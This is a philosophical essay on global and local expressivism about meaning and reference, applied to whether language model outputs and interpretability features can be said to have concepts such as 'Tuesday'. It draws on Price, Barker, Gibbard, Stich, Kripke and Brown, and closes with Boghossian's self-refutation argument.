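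Price also argues from the success of moral expressivism. Suppose people put their moral attitudes into declarative sentences, and call those sentences true or false, because doing so helps them notice disagreements, argue and coordinate. Price thinks the same explanation should work even better for ordinary beliefs, because agreeing on those is even more useful. Simpson replies that this would at most explain the sentence "Grass is green", assuming people already believe that grass is green. Explaining what it is to have that belief might still require appealing to tracking.

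Price thinks local expressivists then face a dilemma. If representation explains nothing about how people talk about trees, there is no reason to appeal to it. If it does explain some feature of that talk, moral expressivists must have failed to explain the same feature in moral talk. Simpson answers that moral talk may not have that feature, or may have it for a different reason. For example, judgements about trees may feel like beliefs because of what they are about, while moral judgements may feel like beliefs because of the kind of attitude they are.

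These replies show that local expressivism is a coherent position, but not that global expressivism is wrong. The two sides can agree that trees cause people to say "tree" and still disagree about whether this gives the word its meaning.

### Representation by inference and by tracking

Price accepts that some words and states track things, as a fuel gauge does, and calls this e-representation, with "e" for "environment". Price distinguishes it from i-representation, with "i" for "inferential", which depends on what an item follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out in a system of reasoning. "Stealing is wrong" i-represents, because it rules out "Nothing is wrong" and, together with "This is stealing", implies "This is wrong", but it doesn't have to track anything. "There is a tree in the garden" plausibly represents in both ways. Price thinks philosophers go wrong when they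 assume that every sentence with the inferential role of a statement must also be connected to a matching piece of the world.

Price and Gibbard also disagree about which kind of representation comes first. Gibbard begins with words like "tree", for which tracking and reference go together, and treats the inferential features of moral language as derived from cases like these. Price begins with inferential role, which all statements have, and treats tracking as an additional function that only some have. A parrot that says "carrot" whenever it sees a carrot supports Price's view. The parrot may track carrots as reliably as a person does, but it can't conclude that the thing in front of it is a vegetable, so tracking doesn't seem to be enough for meaning. Inferential role may not be enough either, as the example of the fictional city suggested.

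In *Do LLMs Speak?* (2026), Leighton applies Price's distinction to the outputs of language models. If a model answers that the capital of France is Paris, the answer supports the conclusion that Paris is in France and rules out Lyon as the capital. People can question the answer, correct it and build on it. Leighton concludes that these outputs have inferential roles and therefore i-represent, even if the models have no intentions. Leighton thinks people who call the outputs meaningless often doubt that they are connected to the world and conclude too quickly that they have no content at all.

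Leighton separates physical tracking from symbolic tracking to ask whether the outputs also e-represent. A thermometer keeps responding to the temperature even if nobody reads it. A map of Pittsburgh doesn't change when a new street opens, so people have to revise it. Likewise, someone has to withdraw the sentence "The cat is on the mat" if the cat has moved. Leighton proposes that symbols of this sort are about the world if people are entitled to treat them that way. This requires a practice in which others can challenge a claim and observations can force its withdrawal. For example, someone who has said that a train arrives at 3 p.m. should stop relying on that claim if no train has come by 3:15.

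The main theories of content disagree about whether such a practice is enough. A causal theory also requires a connection between the word "cat" and cats, and a teleosemantic theory requires the right history. Leighton therefore says that whether a model's outputs e-represent depends on which theory one adopts, and that we can explain how people use the outputs without settling this. Leighton also distinguishes responding to norms from taking responsibility for meeting them. A model may correct itself when challenged without treating its original claim as a commitment.

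Leighton presents the inferential role of the outputs as common ground, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reject it. If a string of words means nothing, nothing follows from it, however many conclusions its readers draw. Leighton answers that the readers' practices give the string its content, much as they do for a map. That may be right about text that people read and discuss, but we learn little from it about features inside a model, which few people ever look at. The bridge feature is in some ways more like the thermometer, because it responds to text about the bridge whether or not anyone is watching. It also affects what the model writes next, but it is less clear that this amounts to an inferential role.

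### Barker's theory of assertion

In *Global Expressivism*, Stephen Barker (2020) argues that Price's global expressivism retains some representationalism. Barker's own version does not rely on minimalism or on the idea that meaning is inferential role, and it is expressivist about statements of what words mean. *Global Expressivism and the Puzzle of Truth-Apt Sentences* (Barker, 2021) develops this version into a theory of which sentences are truth-apt (able to be true or false).

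Barker argues that representing a situation can't be enough to make a sentence truth-apt. A speaker who wants Joe to go might say "Joe ought to leave" or "Joe, leave!", but only the first is truth-apt. A common explanation is that only the first represents a situation. On the standard theory, however, the order also has a content, that Joe will leave, together with a desire for Joe to make it so. Yet the order doesn't become true when Joe leaves.

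Another explanation is that truth-apt sentences can form part of larger ones, as in "If Joe ought to leave, Pang ought to leave". Orders can't follow "if", even when they have the grammar of ordinary statements, as when an officer orders someone by saying "You will be on that train tomorrow". Speakers therefore can't tell from a sentence's grammar whether they can use it after "if". Barker suspects that the best available rule is to use the truth-apt sentences, which would make the explanation circular.

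On Barker's theory, every assertion, including "Grass is green", expresses an internal state that is neither true nor false. Barker gives these states a deliberately bland name, Π-states (Π is the Greek capital letter pi), because they are not beliefs or any other familiar state of mind. Barker thus rejects most philosophers' assumption that an assertion can be true because it expresses a belief that can be true.

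Different things can cause a Π-state. Warm feelings towards Joe may cause the one behind "Joe is good", seeing a flag may cause the one behind "The flag is red", and handling a brick may cause the one behind "The brick is solid". A person can also acquire these states through testimony. The states form a causal network. For example, the state behind "Joe is not good" normally arises when the network excludes the state behind "Joe is good", and the two states tend not to coexist. Speakers know nothing about the network, but they notice that saying both sentences would be contradictory.

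If none of these states is true or false, an assertion must be truth-apt for some other reason, which Barker thinks is how the speaker expresses the state. Someone making an assertion aims to express a Π-state and to show a readiness to give reasons for it, even if only to themselves. Barker calls this defensive expression. Someone who asserts that Joe ought to leave is ready to add that Joe has been rude, or to point in horror at Joe's slovenly habits. Someone who orders Joe to leave may have the same reasons, and may give them if asked, but showing that readiness isn't part of an order's purpose.

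The theory gives a similar account of beliefs and desires. A belief is a disposition to express a Π-state defensively, so it is truth-apt for the same reason as an assertion. A desire is a disposition to say, perhaps only in one's head, something like "If only Joe would leave!". Saying this expresses a state without readiness to defend it, so desires aren't truth-apt.

Barker needs the reasons to be for a Π-state rather than a belief, because otherwise the theory would explain truth-aptness by means of something already truth-apt. The word "reason" may seem to bring the problem back, because a reason is normally a reason to think that something is true. Barker answers that giving reasons consists in producing further sentences and gestures, which express other states in the network. Calling one thing a reason for another is a further assertion, and the same theory applies to it. Barker leaves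 it to empirical research to identify which relations in the network lie behind our talk of reasons, so an important part of the explanation is still missing. Hunches are also a difficult case, because "It's going to rain, I can just feel it" is true or false even though the speaker has almost no reasons to offer.

Barker offers an answer to the embedding problem, which expressivists about any subject face. Someone who says "If Joe ought to leave, Pang ought to leave" isn't asserting that Joe ought to leave and may not be ready to defend it, yet "Joe ought to leave" is still truth-apt there. Barker's explanation is that speakers have a habit of saying "Joe ought to leave" when they aim to express a certain Π-state defensively, and the same habit guides their words after "if", even though they don't have that aim. He calls an utterance guided by such a habit a proto-assertion, and holds that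 a sentence is truth-apt if it is a proto-assertion that the speaker could turn into an assertion just by adding the aim. The officer's sentence doesn't qualify, because the officer is using it to give an order.

Barker also gives an expressivist account of the word "true". A speaker who calls a sentence true is defensively expressing a state that normally arises from a disposition to assert that sentence. This explains why nobody calls an order true, since nobody could be disposed to assert an order. Minimalists explain "true" by listing statements such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", whereas Barker describes what speakers are doing when they use the word. Barker likewise holds that statements about what other people mean express a state of the person who makes them.

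### What global expressivists don't deny

A global expressivist can assert that "Paris" refers to Paris, call the statement true, and say that someone who thinks "Paris" refers to Lyon is mistaken. This makes global expressivism different from the view that all statements about meaning and reference are false, though the two are easy to confuse. Some philosophers hold a view like the second about morality. They think that moral sentences are used to describe a property of wrongness, that there is no such property, and that the sentences are therefore false. Expressivists about morality disagree because they think moral sentences aren't used to describe such a property, and global expressivists can respond similarly about meaning and reference.

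Global expressivists also don't treat such statements as useful fictions. On Barker's theory, someone who says that "Paris" refers to Paris really makes an assertion and is ready to defend it, whereas someone telling a story only pretends to make assertions.

In *Expressivism about Reference and Quantification over the Non-Existent without Meinongian Metaphysics*, Barker argues against the claim that people can use a name to refer to something only because their minds, or those of other speakers, have somehow latched onto that thing or onto whatever defines it. Barker still holds that language refers to things, and calls the opposite view absurd. For example, Barker accepts that "Pegasus" refers to Pegasus, the flying horse of Greek myth, but no flying horse ever caused anyone to use the name. We have to explain its use by what goes on in people's minds and by their dealings with the rest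 of the world. Barker thinks that reference plays no part in explaining the use of other names either. The example of Pegasus doesn't establish this for names of real things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, because real things can affect what people say.

Barker also accepts that some internal states covary with the world. A red flag causes a perceptual state, which leads to a Π-state, which leads the speaker to say "The flag is red". The flag is a cause in this explanation, but Barker claims that we explain nothing more about what the speaker does by adding that the word "flag" refers to flags, or that the sentence is true if and only if the flag is red.

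A local expressivist could reply, as Simpson does to Price, that by "representation" local expressivists just mean this covariation, in which case part of the dispute is about a word. But Barker also argues that covariation can't give sentences their truth conditions. It doesn't apply to mathematics, since numbers don't cause anyone to say anything. It doesn't distinguish speakers' mistakes from correct uses, as with the cow at night. It also isn't enough to make an utterance true or false, since "ouch" covaries with pain but is neither.

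The case of "ouch" shows that covariation can't explain why some utterances are truth-apt and others aren't, but local expressivists may not need it to. They could accept Barker's explanation of truth-aptness and use tracking only to explain why "tree" is about trees, though they would still have to answer the disjunction problem.

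## Concept attribution as a disposition to interpret

Ann uses a language model to arrange her appointments. A colleague asks whether it can handle dates, and she says, "It has the concept of Tuesday." On the expressive reading, Ann is expressing a disposition to interpret the model in a certain way. When the model writes "The dentist can see you on Tuesday", she interprets "Tuesday" as she would in her own speech, and goes to the dentist that day. If the model treats today as Tuesday, she expects it to treat tomorrow as Wednesday. If it writes instead that tomorrow is Friday, she counts this as a mistake rather than concluding that the model uses "Tuesday" to mean Thursday.

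This reading combines ideas from philosophers who were writing about people and animals, so applying it to a language model is a reconstruction. These philosophers disagree with one another, and some weren't expressivists.

### Acting out another's thought

In a passage quoted by Stich (1983) in *A Content Theory of Belief*, W. V. Quine contrasts direct and indirect quotation. Direct quotation reproduces the speaker's words, almost as one might report a bird call. To quote indirectly, as in "He told me that the train was late", a reporter has to imagine the speaker's state of mind and then say what someone in that state would naturally say in the reporter's own language. Quine calls this "an essentially dramatic act", and he thinks we do something similar when we attribute beliefs and wishes, even to a mouse, which has no words to report.

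Such a performance can be more or less faithful, but Quine thought there was no strict standard for it, because what the report must get right depends on its purpose. "It thinks the appointment is on Tuesday" is faithful enough if Ann's colleague only wants to know which day the model will book. The same words could mislead someone who studies how models keep track of time. Quine concluded that reports of belief don't belong in a description of the ultimate structure of reality, although he didn't intend to give them up in daily life.

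Stich turned Quine's idea into an analysis of what such reports mean. On his analysis, when Ann says "The model believes that today is Tuesday", she claims that the model has a belief and performs a tiny play whose script is "Today is Tuesday". The word "that" refers to the play, much as it refers to a gesture in "When the teacher turned round, the boy went like that". Ann is claiming that the model is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead her to say those words sincerely. Stich takes concepts to be the components that recur in different beliefs, so someone who says that the model has the concept of Tuesday is ready to perform many such plays, about appointments, holidays and yesterday's weather.

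Stich requires only similarity because many cases have no sharp boundary. One of his examples is Mrs. T, who gradually loses her memory. Before her illness she clearly believes that President McKinley was assassinated, and late in the illness she clearly doesn't, but she doesn't stop believing it at any particular moment. Two beliefs can be similar in their causes and effects, in the other beliefs that surround them, or in what their words refer to. The context determines which of these matters. Suppose the producers of a quiz show don't want a little girl called Alice to win. One of them might object to a question about Einstein's equation because "she knows that E = mc²", even if she can only recite it. If the producers needed someone to solve a physics problem, they would deny that she knew it. Ann's model might likewise match her in stepping from Tuesday to Wednesday, but have very different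 beliefs about what people do on Tuesdays.

For Stich, however, these attributions are claims about similarity, which can be true or false in a given context. An expressivist can agree that Ann uses her own language to interpret the model, but has to reject Stich's view of what she asserts. For the expressivist, Ann expresses her readiness to perform the plays, and her similarity to the model is one of her reasons for being ready.

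### Kripke's sceptical solution

Saul Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, asks what fact about a person makes it true that they mean addition by "+". Everyone has done only a finite number of additions. All of someone's past answers also fit an operation called quaddition, which agrees with addition on those sums but gives other answers elsewhere. If the person has never added 68 and 57, quaddition might give 5 where addition gives 125. A disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle which operation the person means, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. In a passage quoted in Hill's (2013) review of Allan Gibbard's *Meaning and Normativity*, Kripke adds that the relation between meaning addition and answering 125 is "normative, not descriptive". Someone who means addition *should* give that answer, whether or not they will.

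The same puzzle arises for Ann. If she has tested the model only on dates before 2100, its answers fit "Tuesday", but they also fit "Tuesday before 2100 and Wednesday from then on". Testing later dates rules out this alternative but leaves others like it.

On Kripke's sceptical solution, there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demands. It explains statements about meaning by when people are entitled to make them and what purpose they serve, not by what would make them true. A teacher may say that a child means addition by "+" once the child's answers agree with the teacher's often enough and are never bizarre. Other people then know they can rely on the child to count change. By the same standard, Ann may say the model has the concept of Tuesday once its answers about the days of the week agree with hers over a wide enough range of cases. Her colleagues then let it book their appointments.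 She withdraws the statement if its answers become bizarre.

Commentators usually take Kripke's Wittgenstein to hold that a sentence like "Joe means addition by 'plus'" doesn't state a fact. According to *Semantic Non-factualism in Kripke's Wittgenstein* (Boyd 2017), Byrne and Kusch reject this interpretation. Whichever interpretation is right, the sceptical solution isn't a full expressivist account. It describes when people are entitled to say such a sentence and why saying it is useful, but both can also be described for "It's raining", which helps people decide whether to take an umbrella. An expressivist still has to say what state of mind a speaker expresses by saying that Joe means addition.

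### Gibbard on plans

Gibbard's lecture *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009) combines two claims. The first is that a word's meaning is a matter of how one ought to use it. The second, the expressivist one, is that believing one ought to do something consists in having a certain kind of plan. Someone who thinks there are irreducible facts about what people ought to do could accept the first claim and reject the second. If both are right, a person who says what someone else's word means is voicing a plan for which sentences to accept in that person's situation.

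Gibbard's example is Pierre, who speaks only French and has a dog in plain sight. Gibbard imagines being about to turn into Pierre while still thinking in English, and plans to accept "That's a dog" about Pierre's situation. He then imagines already being Pierre, with all of Pierre's habits of speech, and plans to accept "Voici un chien". Part of believing that "chien" means "dog" is having these two kinds of plan match. Ann also has to decide which of the model's sentences to accept in its position, though the match is easy to overlook because she and the model both use English. She plans to accept "Tomorrow is Wednesday" whenever "Today is Tuesday" is settled.

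This account allows for mistakes. Ann's plan is about what to accept in the model's position, which may differ from what the model will accept. If the model wrongly outputs "Tomorrow is Friday", she need not change her plan, just as we can think that someone who gets a sum wrong still means addition by "+".

One of Gibbard's arguments for the first claim uses an example from physics. In Newton's theory, an object's mass stays constant when the object speeds up, and its momentum is its mass times its velocity. No quantity in Einstein's theory has both properties. Relativistic mass times velocity gives the right momentum, but relativistic mass increases with speed. Proper mass stays constant, but multiplying it by velocity doesn't give the right momentum at high speeds. A Newtonian physicist's habits of speech may not determine which of these the physicist meant by "mass". Gibbard thinks people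 who know all the facts about those habits can still disagree about which sentences the physicist ought to have accepted on learning of Einstein's evidence. He says there is a "quasi-fact" about what the physicist meant.

Hill isn't persuaded, because our ordinary concept of reference could be purely factual but too vague to settle this case. Hill also suggests that the "ought" comes from general norms about belief and acceptance, not from meaning. If Pierre has good evidence that snow is white, he ought to accept "La neige est blanche". We can explain this by two norms: people ought to believe what their evidence supports, and they ought to accept sentences that match their beliefs. The meaning of the French sentence then determines only which belief it matches. If Hill is right, Gibbard hasn't shown that meaning is a matter of how one ought to use words. Someone could still be an expressivist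 about attributions of meaning without accepting that claim, as Barker is.

### Barker on understanding a speaker

On Barker's theory, different kinds of assertion express internal states with different typical causes. Barker holds that when a hearer says "She means that Joe ought to leave", the hearer's own language processing typically causes the state this assertion expresses. The speaker's words set off some of the same activity in the hearer that would occur if the hearer were about to say something with that meaning. The hearer is aware of understanding the speaker but not of this activity. Barker thinks this part of the theory removes what remains of representationalism from global expressivism.

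When Ann reads "See you on Tuesday" from a language model, her language system will probably treat it much like a message from a friend, whether or not the model has any intentions. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, such messages seem meaningful only because readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote them. On Barker's theory, we attribute meaning to other people through the same kind of process, so the fact that it happens in the reader is no reason to think the attribution to the model is mistaken.

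Barker argues that we couldn't learn what someone's words mean from even a complete description of the processes in their head unless we also interpreted the words ourselves. He therefore explains what people are doing when they say what a sentence means, but not what gives the sentence its particular truth conditions. He also leaves open what makes a hearer's judgement about meaning right.

On Gibbard's view, Ann is planning what to accept, while on Barker's she is expressing a state that her language system has produced in her. A disposition to interpret can include both, since she may understand "Tuesday" without effort and then decide how far to rely on the model's use of it.

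### Voicing, reporting and predicting

Three statements that Ann might make are easy to confuse:

1. "The model has the concept of Tuesday."
2. "I am disposed to interpret the model as having the concept of Tuesday."
3. "People will interpret the model as having the concept of Tuesday."

In the first, on the expressive reading, Ann voices her disposition. In the second she reports it, and in the third she predicts what other people will do. Her report is true if she has the disposition, which a psychologist could test by watching how she responds to the model's messages. Her prediction is true if people come to interpret the model that way, which a survey could test.

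Suppose the company that runs the model replaces it overnight with one that names days at random, and Ann hasn't noticed. Her report about how she is disposed to interpret the model is still true, because her disposition hasn't changed. Her colleague Ben, who has seen the new outputs, tells her, "It doesn't have the concept of Tuesday." He is disagreeing with her about the model, not about her psychology. When she sees the outputs, she will take back her statement that the model has the concept, but she can still say that her report was true when she made it.

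Someone can also predict that people will attribute a concept to a system without attributing it herself. If an advertising campaign persuades the public that a talking alarm clock has the concept of Tuesday, Ann can correctly predict that people will interpret the clock that way and add that they are wrong.

If we read the first statement as a report, Ann and Ben also no longer disagree, because "I'm disposed to interpret it that way" and "Well, I'm not" can both be true. On the expressive reading, they disagree because their dispositions clash. *Not Expressivist Enough* gives the example of two people who agree about how dangerous football is but still clash, because one wants to play and the other wants the first not to.

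Ann can still call her first statement true. For a minimalist about truth, she would only be asserting it again, while for Barker she would be expressing her readiness to assert it. The report and the prediction have ordinary truth conditions in the sense that we can say what would make the report true by describing Ann, and the prediction by describing the public. A local expressivist can add that these two describe facts and the first statement doesn't. A global expressivist can't draw the contrast that way, because on that view all three statements express states of Ann's. But the states are different and have different causes, and Ann would defend the first statement by pointing to the model's answers, the report by pointing to her own behaviour, and the prediction by pointing to other people's.

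A claim about a stated standard also differs from an attribution. *Not Expressivist Enough* discusses Dennett's example of Sam, an art critic who promotes his son's paintings. One interpreter notices that Sam judges similar paintings by other artists more harshly, and concludes that he doesn't believe his son's are any good. Another relies on what Sam sincerely says and concludes that he does. They can agree that Sam is sincere and that his judgements are inconsistent, and still disagree about what he believes. The paper therefore divides an attribution of belief into a factual belief that the person meets a certain standard and an acceptance of that standard. "By the standards of a booking assistant, the model has the concept of Tuesday" makes only the factual claim, so Ben could accept it and still ask whether the model has the concept.

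The example doesn't establish expressivism by itself. One interpreter might be wrong about what it takes to have a belief, or the two might be using "believe" in different senses. The argument is aimed mainly at people who already accept an expressivist account of claims that someone *knows* something, since similar disagreements are a large part of the case for that account. The argument also supports a mixed view, on which Ann's statement conveys both some factual information and her acceptance of a standard. On a purely expressive reading, that information would be among her reasons.

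### Labelling a single feature

Suppose Ann now looks inside the model, finds a feature that is most active on passages about Tuesday, and labels it "Tuesday". She can't ask the feature what it means, and it makes no claims that it could later withdraw.

Stich's example of a dog is closer to this case than Pierre is. Fido chases a squirrel, loses sight of it and barks at the foot of an oak tree. It seems natural to say he believes that the squirrel is in the tree, but less so once we learn that he would react the same way to a machine that looked and smelled like a squirrel. When he chases one of these machines, we could say that he mistakes it for a squirrel, or that he correctly believes it is a "furrel", Stich's word for anything that Fido can't tell from a squirrel. Stich thinks that everyday psychology provides no comfortable way to choose between these descriptions, although in many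 contexts it is perfectly true to say that Fido believes there is a squirrel in the tree.

The feature shares even less with Ann than Fido does. It shares some causes and effects with her thoughts about Tuesday, and it may be related to features for other days roughly as those thoughts are related to her thoughts about other days. But Fido sees things, wants things and acts, whereas the feature is only a small part of a system.

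Ann's disposition towards the feature must therefore consist mostly in how she uses the label. She treats high activity at a point in a text much as she would treat a margin note reading "Tuesday". If the feature becomes active at the end of "the day after Monday", she takes the model to have worked out which day that is. She counts activity on a passage about Thursday as a false alarm, and inactivity on the French word "mardi" as a miss. She expects strengthening the feature to make the model more likely to answer "Wednesday" when she asks what day tomorrow is. If the model merely repeated "Tuesday", she would be less confident in the label. She also uses what she knows about Tuesdays to guess how the feature will respond to passages she hasn't seen, such as one about a US presidential election.

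Gibbard's account needs some adjustment because a feature has no sentences that Ann could plan to accept. She can instead plan what to conclude if the feature's activity were her only evidence. For example, she might plan to conclude that a passage is about Tuesday if the feature has a high value at one word and she can't see the text.

Barker's account is harder to adapt because it explains how a hearer understands speech, and a feature doesn't speak. The excerpts that Ann reads are by human writers, and her language processing lets her understand what those writers meant. She takes a further step when she concludes that the feature stands for what the excerpts have in common, which she could have described differently, perhaps as "early in the working week". If another AI model wrote the label and Ann found it in a database, her disposition depends on her trust in that model, as it would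 with testimony from a person. She may repeat the label without knowing which activations she would count as mistakes. With a tool like Anthropic's verbalizer, which describes activations in English, her language system can process whole sentences. Their meaning may then seem obvious to her even when the tool has made up the details.

### What makes one disposition better than another

Ben thinks the feature's label should be "weekday". Suppose he and Ann compare their dispositions by checking 500 new passages, 100 about each day from Monday to Friday. The feature is active on 90 of the passages about Tuesday and on 10 of the other 400. Ann has to count 10 misses and 10 false alarms. Ben has no false alarms, because every passage is about a weekday, but he has to count 400 misses. This gives him a good reason to adopt Ann's interpretation.

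An interpretation can't be judged only by its number of errors. Someone could label the feature "Tuesday, or one of these 10 passages", and would then have only the 10 misses to explain. But that label would be no better than Ann's for predicting whether the feature will activate on the next passage. Ann's interpretation would also be better supported if it fitted evidence she didn't use to choose the label, such as the effects of steering and the model's other features for days of the week.

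How people will use the label also matters. In another example from *Not Expressivist Enough*, Mary sees someone leave a bank at 5 p.m. and is fairly confident it is John. Tom, who wants to go for a drink with John, says Mary believes John left the bank at 5. A police inspector investigating a robbery there says she doesn't, because she isn't confident enough to identify John as the suspect. Tom and the inspector can still agree on exactly how confident she is. Similarly, 20 errors in 500 passages may not matter to someone who uses the feature to search for old appointments, but could matter a great deal to a hospital that uses it to check instructions for a drug patients take only on Tuesdays.

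Ann's interpretation leads to fewer errors than Ben's, and this is an ordinary fact. But someone who calls her interpretation *better* for that reason endorses a standard for interpreting features, and an expressivist will explain that statement in the same way as the original attribution. The theories of content then become competing views about what should guide interpretation. For example, Ann might refuse to call the feature "Tuesday" unless its activity on Tuesdays helped the model during training, because she thinks a feature's history should guide how it is interpreted.

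Gibbard treats theories of meaning in much this way. According to Evers's review of *Meaning and Normativity*, Gibbard thinks that people who disagree about whether meaning depends on the speaker's habits, the community's habits or causal links to the world are disagreeing about which sentences to accept in which conditions. Evers doubts this, because two theories could agree about which sentences to accept and still disagree about what meaning is. Similarly, two researchers might give every feature in a model the same label and count the same activations as mistakes, while one thinks the labels are right because of the model's training and the other because of its present structure. They seem to disagree, but it is hard to find a difference in how they are disposed to interpret the model.

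## Objections to the expressive reading

### Embedding

Suppose a colleague who has doubts about Ann's model says, "If it has the concept of Tuesday, it will book the right day." The colleague isn't expressing a disposition to interpret the model as having the concept. If Ann replies, "It does have the concept of Tuesday," anyone who accepts both statements should conclude that the model will book the right day. But this inference is valid only if "it has the concept of Tuesday" means the same thing in both statements. The expressive reading explains the meaning of these words by the disposition they express, so it doesn't explain what they mean in the colleague's statement, where they express no such disposition.

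This is the embedding problem again. Gibbard's solution starts from a common model of belief, in which a belief leaves some possible worlds open and rules out the rest. The belief that the cat is on the mat leaves open the worlds where the cat is on the mat. For moral beliefs, Gibbard pairs each world w with a system of norms n, a complete set of instructions about what to do, think and feel in any circumstance. The belief that stealing is wrong leaves open the pairs ⟨w, n⟩ in which n forbids stealing. Moral and factual beliefs then have the same logic. Claims are inconsistent if no pair fits all of them, and premises entail a conclusion if every pair that fits all the premises also fits the conclusion.

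*Interpretative expressivism* (Brown 2021) combines these pairs with a view of belief close to Dennett's intentional stance. Many expressivists think that moral statements express something more like a desire or a plan than an ordinary belief. Brown thinks they express beliefs in the full sense, because a person believes whatever they are best interpreted as believing, given their behaviour. On this view, moral beliefs differ from factual ones only in that an interpreter can make sense of them without supposing that the person detects moral facts.

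We can adapt this account to concept attributions by replacing the system of norms with a scheme of interpretation i, though neither Gibbard nor Brown does so. For any system in any circumstance, i determines which concepts to interpret the system as having. A pair ⟨w, i⟩ fits "The model has the concept of Tuesday" if i assigns that concept to the model as it is in w.

Suppose everyone knows that Ann's model names the days of the week correctly in English but not in French. A lenient scheme assigns it the concept of Tuesday, and a strict scheme, which requires both languages, does not. The only open question of fact is whether the model will book the right day. That leaves four pairs:

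| Books the right day? | Scheme | "It has the concept" | "If it has the concept, it will book the right day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | lenient | fits | fits |
| yes | strict | doesn't fit | fits |
| no | lenient | fits | doesn't fit |
| no | strict | doesn't fit | fits |

The inference is valid because only the first pair fits both premises, and in that pair the model books the right day. The words "it has the concept" pick out the same two pairs whether or not anyone asserts them.

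The table also suggests the colleague's state of mind. He hasn't chosen a scheme or predicted the booking, but he is ready to conclude that naming the days in English wasn't enough if the model books the wrong day. Brown gives a similar account of the belief that either stealing is wrong or it never causes pain. Someone can hold this belief without believing either half, if they are disposed to infer one half on learning that the other is false. Expressivists who treat moral and factual beliefs as different kinds of state have trouble saying which kind this belief is.

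Mark Schroeder objects that expressivists aren't entitled to the pairs until they can say what role in someone's psychology makes a belief fit one set of pairs and not another. Brown replies that no single belief has such a role on its own, because an interpreter assigns all of a person's beliefs together. The pairs also don't explain why it is inconsistent to hold two beliefs that no pair fits, when someone can want to eat a cake and also want not to without contradicting themselves. Brown answers that a person whose beliefs ruled out every pair would have no beliefs left that could give them a reason to act, so interpretation would fail.

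The pairs don't show that attributions are expressive, either. A defender of the content reading could use the same table and add that one scheme is correct because it assigns systems the contents they really have. Brown accepts that moral realists could use Gibbard's pairs in a similar way, and so needs a separate argument about motivation. When someone comes to believe that they ought to give more to famine relief, that belief can explain why they give money to a collector at the door, even if they have no particular desire to. According to expressivists, a purely factual belief couldn't explain this by itself. The argument doesn't carry over well to concepts. Ann's belief that the model has the concept of Tuesday affects where she goes on Tuesday only because she wants to see the dentist, and the same is true of her belief that her watch is accurate. An expressivist about concepts needs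 another argument, such as Kripke's that no fact about people settles what they mean.

Barker deals with embedding without using contents. On this view, the colleague's words after "if" are a proto-assertion, guided by the same habit as an assertion, and the whole conditional expresses an internal state. That state typically comes from whatever processing gives people their sense that one thing follows from another. This could explain why Ann's colleagues draw the conclusion, but not why they are right to draw it. The same processing might lead someone to infer that the model has the concept *because* it booked the right day. The second pair in the table is a counterexample to that inference, since it fits both premises but not the conclusion. Barker describes what people are doing when they call an inference valid, but doesn't define validity.

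Using the pairs for the logic conflicts with using Barker's theory for the psychology, because Barker rejects the idea of a content that stays the same whether or not someone asserts it, which is what a set of pairs is meant to model. Brown's approach answers this objection better because it lets an expressivist explain why inferences about concepts are valid.

### Disagreement and error

Ann and Ben disagree about whether to label a feature "Tuesday" or "weekday". On the expressive reading, their disagreement is a clash of dispositions. But people's dispositions can differ without disagreement, as when cats make one person sneeze and not another. The schemes of interpretation help a little, since no pair fits both "It stands for Tuesday" and "It doesn't stand for Tuesday". But "Tuesday" and "weekday" are incompatible labels only on schemes that allow a feature to stand for just one thing.

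Brown discusses an example from R. M. Hare that expressivists often use. A missionary meets cannibals who have a word for commending people, much like "good". The missionary applies "good" to meek and gentle people, and the cannibals apply their word to people who collect a lot of scalps. The missionary and the cannibals still seem to disagree about who is good. If the words were ordinary descriptions, we would probably conclude from such different uses that the words had different meanings and that there was no disagreement.

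Two researchers who label a feature differently may be talking past each other. Suppose one thinks a feature stands for whatever it carries the most information about, and labels it "travel writing about San Francisco". The other thinks it stands for whatever training gave it the function of tracking, and labels it "Golden Gate Bridge". If each uses "stands for" to mean their own preferred relation, both can be right. Price (2014), in *Representationalism Revisited*, describes the same problem with the word "refer". Two philosophers who identify reference with different relations each use their own relation to say what "refer" refers to. Agreeing that the word refers to whatever relation it is really connected to doesn't help, because each will understand that connection in terms of their own relation.

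On the expressive reading, the researchers disagree because both are trying to settle how to interpret the feature. This is an advantage over versions of the content reading on which each theorist gives "stands for" a private meaning. But the missionary example works because both words are used for the same purpose, which isn't always true of labels. If the first researcher is building a search tool and the second is investigating how the model reasons about places, each may be happy for the other to keep a different label. The expressivist should then say that there was no real disagreement, which seems right.

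Many cases of error are straightforward. If Ann labels a feature after reading ten excerpts, and a hundred more change her mind, she can say her first label was wrong, because she now rejects that interpretation. She can also say she may be wrong now, if she thinks better evidence might change her mind again.

The expressive reading doesn't imply that a feature stands for whatever people think it does. Ann can say, "Even if everyone labelled this feature 'Friday', it would still stand for Tuesday." She is judging the imagined case by her own scheme, which interprets a feature by what activates it and what it causes, not by what people there call it.

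It is harder to explain how Ann could be wrong when she has all the evidence and has reasoned about it perfectly. Other people can say that she is wrong by applying their own schemes, but neither they nor Ann can point to a further fact that makes one scheme correct. A defender of the content reading will say that this leaves out the most important kind of mistake, a mistake about what the feature really represents. An interpretationist has much the same problem, since no fact could show the best interpretation to be wrong. The expressive reading can explain the mistakes that researchers find and correct. Whether it needs to explain any others depends on whether there are facts about content of the kind it is meant to do without.

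### Whether denying facts about content undermines itself

On the simplest expressive reading, a label does not describe a content that the feature has. Someone who extends this denial to all content, including the meanings of sentences, seems to reject something they need in order to say anything at all. Paul Boghossian (1990) turned this suspicion into an argument in *The Status of Content*.

Boghossian considers two ways to deny that there are facts about content. One is to say that every statement of the form "Sentence S has the truth condition that p" is false. A review of Boghossian's collection *Content and Justification* explains the problem. A false statement must itself have a truth condition, so this view implies that these statements both have truth conditions and lack them. The other way, which is closer to expressivism, is to say that they aren't the kind of statement that can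 be true or false. Wright (1993), in *Eliminative Materialism*, sets out Boghossian's argument against this view in roughly these steps:

1. On this view, having a certain truth condition isn't a real property of a sentence.
2. Whether a sentence is true depends partly on its truth condition, so being true isn't a real property either.
3. On this view, too, statements about truth conditions can't be true or false.
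4. For a minimalist about truth, any meaningful declarative sentence can be true or false, and these statements are meaningful declarative sentences. Someone who accepts step 3 therefore needs a more demanding notion of truth, on which being true *is* a real property.

Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other.

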